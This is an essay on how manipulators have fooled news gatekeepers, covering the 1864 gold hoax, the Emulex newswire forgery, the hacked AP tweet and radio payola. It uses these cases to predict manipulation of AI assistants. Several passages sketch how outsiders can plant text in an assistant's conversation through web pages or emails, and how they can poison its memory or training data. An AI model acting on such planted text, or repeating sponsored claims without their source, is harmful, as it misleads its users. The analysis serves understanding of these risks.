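# How manipulators adapted to wire services, broadcasting, search and social feeds, and what that predicts for AI assistants

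## How gatekeepers choose, and what there is to fool

In media studies, a gatekeeper is a person, organisation or system that selects which information reaches many others. Newspaper editors and radio programmers are gatekeepers, and so is the software that ranks search results or fills a social feed. Gatekeepers have to choose because far more material exists than any audience can take in, and anyone who wants an audience has a reason to influence the choice. Most people do this openly, with a press release or an advertisement. A manipulator gets material past a gatekeeper by deceiving it, or its audience, about where the material came from, who paid for it, how popular it is or how relevant it is. The newest gatekeepers are AI assistants, language-model products such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer questions or carry out tasks, often after searching the web, and manipulators are already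 trying to deceive them.

### Mr. Gates and his reject box

The word "gatekeeper" comes from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, who in the 1940s studied how to change people's eating habits. He pictured food moving along channels with gates, where either a fixed rule or a person, the gatekeeper, decided what went through.

David Manning White, a journalism researcher, applied the idea to a newsroom in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964). He got the help of a wire editor at a Midwestern morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. A wire editor picks stories from the wire services, agencies such as the Associated Press that send the same reports to many papers. For one week in February 1949, the editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", kept every piece of copy he rejected. Each night, after finishing his pages, he wrote on each piece why he had rejected it, if he could remember.

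Mr. Gates, the wire editor White studied, had received about 12,000 column inches from three agencies and printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective", and some of the editor's notes are ("He's too Red"). But of the 1,333 reasons in White's table, 910 were about choosing among reports of the same event, and 640 of those were lack of space. Only 18 were "propaganda" or something similar. A story with a good chance of making the front page at 7:30 might not be worth the space at 11, because the page had filled up. When the three agencies covered the same event, Mr. Gates preferred the clear and concise version. Hardly any of his notes concerned whether a story was true. So for someone who wanted a story in that paper, getting a brief version onto the wire early would have helped much more than changing the editor's politics.

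Later researchers gave Mr. Gates an even smaller role, because a good part of the choosing had happened before the copy reached his desk. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, argue that White overstated the editor's power, since the agencies had already narrowed the world's events to a few similar sets of reports. Gold and Simmons, in a study that Whitney (1982) describes, looked at 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press circuit for state, national and international news. They ranked the kinds of story by how much the wire carried and by how much the papers printed, and the two rankings agreed with a coefficient of .915, where 1 would mean they were identical. Gieber (1956) wrote that a telegraph editor, in principle, uses skill and judgement to pick what readers need. But by White's later account, the editors Gieber studied at 16 Wisconsin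 dailies were "passive" and did not critically examine what came in.

The sociologist Michael Schudson made a related complaint in *The sociology of news production* (1989). As Roth (2021) quotes him in *The New Gatekeepers*, the gate metaphor treats information as "a pristine material that comes to the gate already prepared". But people make news, as when a press officer drafts a statement or a reporter decides whom to call. Roth thinks the complaint has lost its force online, because Google and Facebook select stories they had no hand in producing. That seems half right. The platform did not write the article, but whoever did may have prepared it for the platform's ranking by shaping its headline, links and timing. The complaint applies fully to AI assistants, because they compose their own answers.

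The internet still has gatekeepers, at least as *The New Gatekeepers* defines them, which is as those who control what the public sees "without great effort on the audience's part". The first page of search results fits that definition, because few people want to look through the other pages. The paper's author, the legal scholar Ashutosh Bhagwat, argues that the old gatekeepers drew their power from scarcity, since a city could support only a handful of newspapers and three networks dominated American television. He argues that this power collapsed once everyone could publish. Attention is now scarce, as printing presses and frequencies used to be.

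### Four steps of selection

Selection in all these systems has four steps: intake, choice, presentation and correction. A manipulator can interfere at any of them.

Intake is everything a gatekeeper could choose from. Becker and Vlad, in the *Handbook of Journalism Studies*, describe a television newsroom's intake as press releases, general mail, other newspapers, reporters' tips, police and fire radio, and phone calls. A search engine's intake is the pages its software has collected, and a social feed's is whatever its users post. Some intakes are hard to get into, such as that of a wire service that takes reports only from its own staff and known contacts, while others are open to anyone with an account. The Iowa figures suggest how much intake alone can determine what gets chosen.

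Gatekeepers can seldom check directly for the quality they care about, such as truth, importance or usefulness, at the speed they work. Instead they rely on a signal, an observable feature that usually accompanies that quality, such as a letterhead, a link from another site or a "like". A signal stays reliable as long as faking it takes more effort or money than the result is worth. Once many people depend on the gatekeeper, manipulators have more to gain, and a signal that worked well in a small system becomes worth faking. The four older gatekeepers compare as follows.

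| Gatekeeper | What it selected on | What was cheap to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Wire services | A sender the desk recognised, and a release in the usual form | A letterhead, a caller's identity |
| Broadcasters | The judgement of a disc jockey or producer, and material ready for air | A free choice (by paying the chooser in private), or the look of independent reporting |
| Search engines | Words on the page and links from other pages | Stuffed words, links made for the purpose |
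| Social feeds | Likes, shares, comments, followers | Accounts, and the clicks they produce |

Early research treated gatekeeping as a choice between running an item and rejecting it. Shoemaker, Vos and Reese, in the same handbook, note that gatekeepers also decide how much space an item gets, where it goes, what pictures run with it and how often it comes back. White had learned this from his own editing. On a copy desk in Peoria in 1947, he handled the columns of Westbrook Pegler, an arch-conservative whom he disliked, and tried to be fair. According to Reese and Ballinger, the managing editor then remarked that Pegler's columns had been getting shorter. Presentation also affects how much the audience learns about an item's origin. A reader who sees "the company said" can discount what follows, but if the gatekeeper drops those three words, the company's claim goes out on the gatekeeper's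 own authority.

Correction comes afterwards, as a retraction, a deleted account or a lower ranking. It tends to be the slow step, and it can fail even when no manipulator is involved. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia. As of August 2026, it appeared to have updated no article since 24 April, and more than 13,000 suggested edits were waiting in its queue. AI systems kept citing it, roughly 356,000 times by one estimate. A false entry added before the freeze would still be feeding into their answers.

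### Manipulation and ordinary promotion

Trying to influence a gatekeeper is not wrong in itself. A charity might send an editor a press release under its own name, timed for a quiet news day, and a shop might rewrite its web page so that a search engine can identify what it sells. Both are promoting themselves by adapting to the gatekeeper, but neither misleads anyone about anything that matters. Sending the charity's release under a forged letterhead would be manipulation, because it would deceive the editor about the source. Hidden payment deceives people about sponsorship, and bought "likes" deceive them about popularity. A page that shows a search engine one text and its visitors another gives the engine false evidence of its relevance.

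That list deliberately omits truth, because a true story can arrive through a forged sender and a minister can lie at a press conference under his own name. The minister's lie may do more harm, but it does not depend on faking the signal the gatekeeper relies on, because the news desk knows who is speaking and can print his name. The definition therefore excludes a great deal of ordinary dishonesty, but an outsider can often apply it without first settling who is right about the facts.

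This line is harder to draw with AI assistants. Klonick and DiResta note that brands and creators work to get assistants to pick up their content, a practice known as generative engine optimisation (GEO). Suppose a maker of running shoes publishes a page under its logo on its own site that compares ten shoes and puts its own first. Any visitor can see whose list it is. An assistant fetches the page and tells a runner that the shoe "ranks first in a comparison of ten". The runner is now mistaken about the source, because the assistant left out the company's name even though the page showed it. If the company only hoped for a mention, this looks like promotion plus a fault in the assistant's presentation. If it wrote the page because it expected assistants to leave out its name, it is hard to see how the page differs from an unsigned advertisement. The page is identical in both cases, and the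 difference lies in the company's intention, which outsiders will rarely be able to prove.

### Where an AI assistant's information comes from

An assistant's answers can come from what the model learned in training, from pages it fetches in response to a question, or from the conversation and any stored memory.

Developers first train the model by running an enormous body of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The texts leave traces in the parameters, which later let the model state that Paris is the capital of France without consulting a stored copy of any text. The training text ends at some date, so information about anything later has to come from elsewhere.

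Elsewhere, the usual method is retrieval. The product turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches pages or short extracts, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer from this material. The search system selects sources when it ranks pages, and the model selects again when it uses some and ignores the rest. A trick that worked on search rankings may also affect the answer.

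Outsiders can see very little of this. Promptwatch, an analytics company, measured the share of ChatGPT's search citations that went to the discussion site Reddit. Klonick and DiResta report that this share held steady at 3.83 per cent until 7 August 2026 and averaged 0.52 per cent from 14 to 17 August. Nobody outside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, knows for certain why it fell. White could ask Mr. Gates to write his reasons on the stories he rejected, but Promptwatch could only count ChatGPT's citations.

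The conversation is the remaining source. It holds the user's messages, any files or emails the user has shared, and the text of any pages the assistant has opened. Some products also save notes from earlier sessions, called memory, and insert them into later ones. Strangers normally can't type into someone else's conversation, but they can write a web page or send an email that the assistant opens, and their words then enter the same stream of text as the user's.

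The three routes differ greatly in how long a planted falsehood lasts. Someone can take down a corrupt web page, and the next search may no longer return the falsehood. A false note in stored memory stays until the user or the company finds and deletes it. A falsehood absorbed in training stays in that model, and the developer has to train the model further, replace it or work around the falsehood.

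### How many people rely on assistants

AI assistants already have a very large audience. OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people surely use both. They also include people who use the assistants for any purpose, such as homework or holiday plans.

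Surveys come closer to measuring reliance. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of respondents across several countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent in 2025 and 11 per cent in 2024. More respondents, 57 per cent, had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine that week without asking for one. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes.

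News is a much smaller use of chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15 per cent of American adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and that 65 per cent never do. A manipulator with a political message would still reach more people elsewhere. Someone with a product to sell or a reputation to clean up has more to gain from influencing the answers to everyday factual questions.

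People who use assistants for such questions mostly believe the answers. In Simon's survey, 75 per cent of them trusted what they got, although only 21 per cent gave more reliable information as a reason for using AI, against 64 per cent who named speed and ease. It is harder to say whether they check the answers. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4 per cent of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19 per cent for search engines. But only 9 per cent used chatbots for news at all, so nearly half of those users claim to click through regularly. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate such habits.

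### A record of the ones that got caught

The record of manipulation is biased because a manipulation enters it only when someone discovers it or the person behind it confesses or boasts. The most successful ones, which nobody noticed, are missing. White's study has the same gap. His box held the stories Mr. Gates rejected, but a planted story that fooled him would have been in the paper, among the 1,297 inches that White sorted by subject without checking their origin. Bhagwat makes a similar point about the era of three networks, when the public had no way to notice what broadcasters left out, including the CIA's secret coups.

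Missing cases distort some conclusions more than others. One well-documented case is enough to show that a method has worked at least once, but how often it works is mostly guesswork, because nobody knows how many attempts succeeded undetected. Clumsy schemes, very large ones and those that ended in court are probably overrepresented among the known cases. A jump in the number of known cases may mean more manipulation, or only that somebody started looking. While missing cases hide successes, boasts can make manipulation look more effective than it is, since people who sell influence have every reason to exaggerate what they can do.

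Experiments solve part of the problem. A researcher who plants false items knows about every attempt, including those that no gatekeeper noticed, and can calculate the true success rate for that set-up. But real manipulators choose their own targets and keep trying until something works, so even a careful experiment is weak evidence of how common manipulation is.

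## Wire services: forging a trusted sender

Mr. Gates seldom asked whether a story was true, and for agency copy he hardly needed to. Papers subscribe to a news agency to avoid paying for their own correspondents everywhere, and an Iowa editor who telephoned Washington to confirm each dispatch would lose much of that saving. So the desk checks only that a dispatch came from the agency, then trusts its contents on the agency's reputation. Other desks make the same decision on the same night, so someone who impersonates the agency can get a false story into every paper in the city, whereas fooling one reporter produces only one false story.

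In 1864, the New York Associated Press, which its member papers had controlled since 1848, received telegrams at a central office in the city. Four editors described what happened next in a petition to President Lincoln, printed in *Union Letters, Orders, Reports*. Staff wrote out each report on tissue paper by the "manifold" process, which made several copies at once, and a messenger took a sealed envelope to each member paper. The night desk could recognise an agency report by its paper, handwriting, envelope and messenger, all of which were familiar to anyone who had worked in a New York newsroom.

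### The gold hoax of 1864

By the spring of 1864, Joseph Howard Jr., city editor of the *Brooklyn Eagle* and a former *New York Times* correspondent, had lost heavily speculating in stocks and gold. The price of gold rose whenever the Civil War looked likely to drag on, so he decided to forge some bad news. According to Peter Cozzens's account for HistoryNet, Howard first showed a broker an "advance copy" of a presidential proclamation, which he claimed to have got from secret sources in Washington. The broker agreed that it would push gold up, and Howard then bought a large quantity.

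On the night of 17 May he dictated the text to Francis Mallison, a young reporter on the *Eagle*. It was a fake proclamation in which Lincoln called for a day of fasting and 400,000 more men, with a compulsory draft if too few volunteered. New York had seen deadly draft riots the summer before. Mallison wrote out the copies in the Associated Press style, on stolen agency paper, with a stylus stolen from the *New York Tribune*. He then hired a boy to pose as the agency's messenger and deliver them between three and four in the morning, when the editors would have gone home and left the foremen in charge.

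At most offices the foremen immediately cut the sheets into small pieces and gave them to the compositors to set in type. After that, nobody could read the whole document and become suspicious.

The night editor of the *Times* was still at work when the proclamation arrived at 3:30. According to The Civil War Monitor's *Fake News, 1864*, he noticed that the envelope was not the kind the Associated Press usually used, the handwriting was unfamiliar and the hour was odd. The boy who delivered it had also left at once. The editor sent the sheets to the Associated Press office and asked where they had come from. The office replied that the proclamation was "false as hell", according to the Lehrman Institute's *Manton Marble (1834-1917)*. The *Daily News* consulted the *Times* and also held the story. The boy found the *Tribune* locked. The *Herald* printed the proclamation, but its editors stopped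 the copies before they left the building. Only the *World* and the *Journal of Commerce* distributed it.

General John A. Dix, who commanded the army in New York, collected three of the forged manuscripts that day and told the secretary of war that the forgery was, in handwriting and everything else, "admirably calculated to deceive" (*Major-General John A. Dix to Edwin M. Stanton, May 18, 1864*). Yet the handwriting helped give it away at the *Times*. The sheets could probably fool a foreman in a hurry, but not an editor who saw the agency's copy every night and had a few minutes to ask about it. The *World* and the *Journal of Commerce* had no editor on the premises. Both papers opposed Lincoln, so the story may also have suited them, but the four petitioners, including the *Tribune*'s representative, told Lincoln that any daily in the city could have been fooled.

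By morning a crowd had gathered at the *Journal of Commerce*, where its financial editor assured them that the proclamation must be genuine because it had come over the Associated Press wires. Gold rose about ten per cent. The Associated Press issued a public denial at eleven. Manton Marble, the *World*'s editor, stopped sales, offered a reward for the forger's name and recalled the bundles bound for Europe on a steamer.

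The government punished the wrong people first. Lincoln ordered the army to arrest the two papers' editors and seize their offices. Secretary of War Edwin Stanton also suspected that the Independent Telegraph Company, a competitor of the Associated Press, had transmitted the text. Soldiers ransacked its Washington office and jailed the staff, and the army shut its branches in New York, Philadelphia and Harrisburg. The company had not transmitted the forgery, which a boy had carried across the city by hand. Lincoln soon withdrew the order to arrest the editors, but the *World* did not appear again until 22 May. According to Civil War Months' *The Gold Hoax*, the government paid no compensation to the papers, the telegraph company or the people it had jailed.

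The broker Howard had consulted as a precaution recognised the proclamation and tipped off Dix, and officers arrested Howard on 20 May. He confessed and spent about fourteen weeks in a military fort before Lincoln released him. The *Times* then hired him back. Ronald Coddington writes in The Civil War Monitor that Howard profited from the rise in gold, while Cozzens says that nobody knows whether he made any money, which seems the safer view.

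The forgery was close to the truth. The Lincoln Memorial Shrine's *The Gold Hoax* reproduces a note Lincoln wrote that day, which says he had signed "a very modest paper" the night before about drafting 300,000 men. The uproar led him to put off announcing the draft for two months.

The petitioners wrote that the closures had alerted editors and telegraph companies to the need for vigilance. They were asking Lincoln for a favour, so this is weak evidence that anyone's habits changed.

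### Emulex, August 2000

By 2000 many companies sent their news to journalists and investors through press-release wires such as Business Wire, PR Newswire and the much newer Internet Wire, which distributed releases for a fee. These services did no reporting, so an editor who used them was trusting only that a release came from the company named at the top.

Mark Jakob, 23, had worked at Internet Wire until that August. On 17 and 18 August he sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a Californian maker of network equipment, at an average of $80. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. But Emulex rose above $113, and by 24 August Jakob had lost more than $97,000 on paper. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000), described what he did next in a complaint it filed a week later.

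That evening, using an alias and a computer at his community college, he emailed Internet Wire a release in Emulex's name. It falsely announced that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts and that a reported profit would become a loss. Internet Wire published it at 9:30 the next morning, as the market opened. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it. In the next 16 minutes 2.3 million shares changed hands, the price fell by almost $61 to $43, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was a fake. Once trading resumed, the shares recovered and closed at $105.75.

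In the 43 minutes between the release and the headline, the share price slipped from $113 to about $103, according to a case study from the Arthur W. Page Society (2002), an association for corporate communicators. That was not remarkable for so volatile a stock. The price collapsed only after Bloomberg News, which ran the headline, repeated the claims. CNBC, Dow Jones and CBS MarketWatch followed. Jakob had forged a message from Emulex to a small newswire, and when Bloomberg accepted it, his claims gained the backing of Bloomberg's reputation, which he could never have forged directly. That March, a fake that fooled no newswire had done much less damage. Someone posted a bogus earnings warning about Lucent on a Yahoo message board, made to look like a PR Newswire release, and Lucent's shares fell by about 4 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Lucent was a much larger company and the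 fake claim was milder.

Internet Wire's policy was to call the source of each release and verify it, a spokesman told CNNfn (2000), but he wasn't sure that anyone had done so this time. Emulex said that nobody had called. Sam Ali of the *Star-Ledger* explains in *Hoax is a wake-up call for investors* (2000) that Jakob, who knew the procedure, persuaded one of the two people on the night shift that colleagues had already approved the release during the day. The text itself should also have worried someone. The president of Business Wire told Seth Sutel of the Associated Press, for *Internet Wire Increasing Security Following Hoax* (2000), that the headline didn't match the text, the wording was garbled and the reversal in earnings was suspiciously sudden.

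A call-back works only if it meets three conditions. The person checking has to use a number the newswire already holds, because the number on a forged release will reach the forger. Someone has to answer, which was less likely at Emulex's headquarters, where it was 6:30 a.m. when it was 9:30 a.m. in New York. And the call has to happen before publication, even late at night or when the newswire is short-staffed. The *Times* editor met all three conditions in 1864 when he sent the sheets to the agency's own office, which was nearby and open, and held the story until the answer came.

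After the hoax, Internet Wire promised more thorough checks, especially overnight. Dow Jones decided to call every company behind an Internet Wire release until it felt reassured, its managing editor told CBS News for *The $2.5 Billion Scam*. Bloomberg began naming the newswire that had supplied each release so that readers could judge the source. All three acted voluntarily. Investors who had lost money sued Internet Wire and Bloomberg, but Judge Milton Pollack ruled that neither negligence nor ignoring their own standards made the companies liable, according to IR Magazine's *What we've learned from the great newswire hoax of a year ago*. The stronger pressure was commercial, because a newswire that editors have to double-check is worth little to its customers. PR Newswire spent that week reassuring news organisations about its own procedures.

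The trading halt limited the damage, but trades made before it stood, so investors who had sold at the bottom took the loss. Jakob profited despite the quick correction. He made a little over $54,000 by closing his short position during the fall, then bought 3,500 more shares while they were cheap and sold them the following Monday for a profit of more than $186,000. Over three-quarters of his gain came from the recovery, which only he could be sure would happen. According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, and a civil court ordered him to repay about $353,000, including interest and the losses he had avoided, and fined him a further $102,642.

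### Stolen log-ins

The established newswires told reporters in 2000 that password-protected websites and strict call-backs would stop a forger. Hackers later targeted the passwords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine People Charged In Largest Known Computer Hacking And Securities Fraud Scheme*, they broke into Marketwired, PR Newswire and Business Wire between February 2010 and August 2015 and stole about 150,000 press releases before publication. One hacker told another that he had the log-in details of 15 Business Wire employees.

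The hackers passed the releases to stock traders, who sent back "shopping lists" of the companies whose releases they wanted next. The traders traded ahead of more than 800 announcements, often with very little time to act. The SEC (2015) alleged that on 1 May 2013, after a company sent a newswire a lowered forecast 36 minutes before publication, traders began betting against its shares within ten minutes and made $511,000.

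This was theft more than manipulation, because the hackers took news and planted none. But they got in by posing as the newswires' employees and customers, as a forger would, and anyone who can open a company's unpublished release may well be able to submit one in its name. A call-back doesn't stop this kind of intruder, because the newswire calls back only when somebody asks it to publish something.

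The traders' profits exposed them. SEC staff searched trading records for suspicious patterns and found bursts of dealing just before the stolen releases came out. Trading on only a handful of releases would have left much less evidence. Prosecutors charged nine people and put the illegal gains at about $30 million, while the SEC sued 32 defendants and alleged more than $100 million. The courts sentenced one hacker to 30 months in prison (*Hacker Sentenced To 30 Months In Prison*) and two traders to 48 and 60 months. Three of the nine people charged were still at large in March 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Hedge Fund Manager Sentenced to 60 Months' Imprisonment*.

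Prosecution did not stop the people it couldn't reach, and it could displace their hacking to another source of unpublished news. The SEC (2019) alleged that Oleksandr Ieremenko, one of the accused Ukrainian hackers, broke into EDGAR, the SEC system through which companies file their reports, in 2016, the year after the charges. It alleged that he took draft results that some companies had uploaded as tests, and that traders used them to deal ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million.

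Hackers can also use stolen log-ins to publish false news. On 23 April 2013 the Associated Press's Twitter account announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. A US grand jury later described the method in *United States of America v. Ahmad 'Umar Agha and Firas Dardar* (2018). The hackers emailed AP staff from a genuine United Nations refugee agency account that they had taken over. The email linked to a page that asked for a log-in, and at least one employee entered one. The hackers used it to get into the Twitter account, change the password and post the message. An AP reporter said the "impressively disguised" email had arrived less than an hour before the post.

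The false message went out on AP's Twitter account but never on its news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013), so no newsroom received it as a dispatch. Twitter had no editors to check it before it went to the account's nearly two million followers. Some of the readers were probably trading programs. KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets* quotes a security specialist who blamed the market's drop on programs that scan news feeds for alarming words and sell automatically. He was an outside observer, but the speed of the drop makes his explanation plausible. Reuters estimated that the fall briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500 index of large American companies. AP denied the report from another account within minutes, and the market recovered almost as fast.

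The attack succeeded because anyone with the password could use the account. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone, would have made the theft harder, although a convincing fake page can ask for the code as well. Attackers can also imitate warnings to staff. When the group attacked the satirical website *The Onion* two weeks later, the management emailed employees about the hackers and told them to change their passwords. The hackers sent out a copy of that email with a link to their own page, and at least two more employees handed over their log-ins. The authorities charged two of the alleged hackers in 2016, when the FBI believed both were living in Syria, and indicted them in 2018.

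### A false call-up in Poland

The Syrian group had already used a news agency to spread Assad's side of the war. In August 2012, according to the same indictment, it took over a Reuters Twitter account to post false reports about the conflict, and it planted another false report in a journalist's blog on the Reuters website. The hackers supported Assad, but it is less clear whether they took orders from his government. Attribution is also uncertain in a better-documented case from Poland, where officials accused Russia of using the national news agency.

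At 2 p.m. on Friday 31 May 2024, the website of the state-owned Polish Press Agency (PAP) carried a forged dispatch announcing that Poland would call up 200,000 people on 1 July and send them to Ukraine. PAP withdrew it, but it reappeared twenty minutes after the first version, and PAP withdrew it again (Notes from Poland, *Fake Polish Press Agency reports on sending troops to Ukraine*, 2024). The second appearance shows that deleting a forgery does little while the forger can still get in. PAP told Polskie Radio that evening that it had found and blocked the weakness the intruder had used.

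An agency story normally spreads from the wire to its subscribers and then to everyone who quotes them, as Jakob's forgery did through Bloomberg's headline. The Polish forgery failed near the start of that chain. The prime minister's chief of staff denied the story fifteen minutes after it first appeared, and a minister thanked Polish journalists for spotting it so quickly. The subject was believable, since the foreign minister had said that week that Poland should not rule out sending troops. But the dispatch looked unprofessional, according to The Independent, and a government can deny a military call-up immediately and with authority. The timing can't have helped either. Howard and Jakob sent their forgeries to thinly staffed desks at night, while this one appeared on a working afternoon, when the people who could deny it were awake.

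Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed Russia and linked the attack to the following week's European elections. PAP reported that prosecutors had opened an inquiry into disinformation on behalf of foreign intelligence, without identifying a suspect. The forgery is beyond dispute, but the case for Russian involvement rests on what Polish officials said that day and a plausible motive.

### Releases on paid newswires in 2025

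Paid newswires still publish releases that someone later disowns. In September 2025 UTime, a phone maker listed on Nasdaq, announced through GlobeNewswire that its management and board were unchanged, after an unauthorised press release. It blamed a former employee for spreading misinformation, according to ESG News' *GlobeNewsWire Updates* (2025). If the disputed release concerned who ran the company, as UTime's reply suggests, it exposes a gap in the call-back, in which the newswire phones the company to ask whether a release is genuine. When two sides claim to run the company, the answer depends on which one takes the call.

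Corrections can also be very slow. On 4 September 2025, GlobeNewswire's *Notice to Disregard* (2025) told readers to ignore a release it had issued on 31 March, in which a firm called AIXOR launched an AI trading product, Genesis AI Pro 5.0. The notice gives no reason, so the release may have been forged, fraudulent or merely mistaken. Emulex's share price had fallen by more than half, which gave the company a strong reason to phone the exchange. A release that moves no share price can stay up for five months because nobody who could correct it is checking it.

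News organisations publish newswire copy on their own sites. Australia's national agency does so in its AAP Releases (2025) section, which ran to 232 pages in November 2025. Fortune's *Press Releases* (2025) page carried a "curated ranking" of the world's ten best hair transplant clinics, alongside an invitation to businesses to place their own announcements in "premium publications". Nothing suggests that anyone forged the ranking. It would pass if a newswire called the sender, confirmed the name and checked the password, because those checks establish who sent a text, not whether the ten clinics are the best. Readers of that page can allow for this because they see the heading "Press Releases", but people won't see the heading if someone, or an AI assistant, repeats the ranking to them and credits it to *Fortune*.

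## Broadcasting: paying or supplying the person who chooses

Forgers who sent false stories to newspapers and newswires had to fool the editor on duty. In broadcasting, the person who chose the material often knew where it came from, because a manipulator had paid him to choose it or had supplied it ready-made. The audience didn't know, and sometimes his employer didn't either.

A radio station playing three-minute records can fit at most twenty into an hour, and fewer with advertisements. Unlike a newspaper, which can add pages on a busy day, it cannot add airtime. *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting* (Kielbowicz and Lawson, 2004) describes how competition from network television pushed radio in the 1950s towards recorded music introduced by disc jockeys. Stations received far more records than they could play. *Radio's Payola Scandal* (Balasubramanian, 2023) reports that Joseph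 Finan, a Cleveland disc jockey, told Congress that most of his colleagues couldn't even listen to them all. Record companies believed that a record nobody heard on the radio would not sell, so a disc jockey, often on a small salary, controlled airplay worth a great deal to them.

Television news producers had time to fill every evening and too little money to fill it with their own reporting. Someone who wanted to influence them could offer a finished report instead of a bribe.

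### Payments to disc jockeys

Payola is secret payment to someone in broadcasting for playing or promoting something. The word dates from the 1930s, but music publishers were paying performers to sing their songs long before that. *Payola*, a set of economics lecture notes by Maloney, describes how the big publishers joined an association in 1916 to end the practice, but it continued. In 1939 a union of "song pluggers", who promoted songs to performers, began fining publishers who paid, but by 1944 the pluggers were paying out of their own pockets.

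Congress came across payola while investigating rigged television quiz shows. A department-store owner, Max Hess, admitted paying $10,000 to get an employee onto *The $64,000 Question* so that the employee could mention the store. In late 1959 the president of a songwriters' guild wrote to the House investigators that bribes also determined much of the music on the air, and they widened their inquiry.

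Witnesses described payments from a few dollars to several hundred dollars per song. Some disc jockeys made several thousand dollars a year this way, more than doubling their salaries. David Maynard of WBZ in Boston acknowledged receiving more than $6,800 between 1957 and 1959. Earl Kintner, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the practice involved hundreds of disc jockeys and other station staff in 56 cities and 25 states. Some distributors raised the money by selling records that manufacturers had given them free. Some record companies paid a disc jockey's mortgage or gave him a share in the business.

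The disc jockeys mostly admitted taking the money but denied selling airplay. Maynard said the companies had paid him to promote records at dances that were not broadcast. Finan said they had paid him to listen to their records, with no promise to play them. These explanations are hard to disprove, because only the disc jockey knew why he picked one record over another.

Dick Clark, the host of *American Bandstand*, had an even better defence, which was that he had taken no money from outside firms. But he had interests in several music publishers and record companies whose songs he featured. The committee's investigators concluded that he had pushed those songs, though a statistician he hired disputed the figures. ABC, his network, made him sell his music businesses. An investigator can look for a cheque that arrived just before a song aired, but a part-owner needs no cheque because he profits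 whenever the record sells.

Listeners assumed a record was on the air because someone who knew music liked it or because many people were requesting it. The Federal Trade Commission under Earl Kintner therefore treated undisclosed payola as deceptive.

### A rule borrowed from the post office

American law already had a rule against hidden sponsorship, which Congress had borrowed from postal law. Magazines paid a subsidised postal rate, and some ran advertisements that looked like articles. The Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912 required publishers who used that rate to mark such paid matter "advertisement". The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1913, reasoning that a publisher who refused could still post his magazine at the full rate.

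Broadcasters also had a public privilege, the use of the airwaves, and some members of Congress expected them to abuse it in the same way. The Radio Act of 1927 required a station that received money or anything else of value for broadcasting something to announce who had paid for it or supplied it. Congress kept the rule in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate broadcasting.

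For years regulators hardly needed the sponsorship disclosure rule, because companies that paid for radio shows wanted everyone to know, and many put their names in the titles. In its 1940 report the FCC recorded only three complaints under the rule.

Groups with political aims had more reason to hide their involvement. The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, supplied radio programmes that some stations passed off as their own. Other programmes came from a vaguely named "Citizens Committee" or "Civic League". After unlabelled political announcements in the 1944 election campaign, the FCC required stations to identify the group behind any political programme, even if the group had given them only scripts or recordings.

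The rule put the duty on the station, which left a gap for payola because a disc jockey could take the money without telling his employer. The FCC was also reluctant to act. Its commissioners routinely accepted gifts from the companies they licensed, and its chairman, John Doerfer, resigned in March 1960 after Congress learned that he had lied about his contacts with one of those companies.

Congress closed the gap that September with the *Communications Act Amendments, 1960*, which kept the station's duty to make an announcement and added duties for everyone who might know about a payment.

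| Who | What the 1960 law required |
|---|---|
| The station | Announce during the broadcast who paid for or supplied the material, and make reasonable efforts to find out from staff and suppliers |
| An employee who takes payment, and the outsider who pays | Tell the station before the broadcast |
| Anyone who pays or takes payment to put something into a programme during its production | Tell the recipient's employer, the programme's buyer or the station before the broadcast |
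| Anyone who supplies a programme | Pass on what they know about such payments |

Employees, payers and producers who did not disclose a payment risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A station that broke the rules risked $1,000 for each day of the violation. Each person who knows of a payment is supposed to tell the next, until the listener learns of it. This works only if someone is willing to disclose the payment, so a payer and a disc jockey who both want secrecy can keep it hidden by breaking the law together.

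Payment remained legal. According to the FCC, a record company may pay a station to play its records if the station announces the payment in time. The industry also won a large exemption. In March 1960 the FCC had declared that stations had to announce even free records and props. About 500 stations protested, and Congress overruled the FCC, with lawyers for the broadcasters and networks helping on the wording. Under the final rules, a station could accept a free copy of a record without telling its listeners, but several copies of the same record might count as payment.

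### Payola after the ban

Stations fired some disc jockeys and made others sign statements that they would refuse payola. Many managers also took the choice of records away from disc jockeys and drew up central playlists. Balasubramanian credits the law with returning honesty to the business, because only a few documented cases followed. That is weak evidence, since both parties to an illegal payment have good reason to leave no documents. With central playlists, a record company could get its song played on every shift by winning over one manager instead of each disc jockey.

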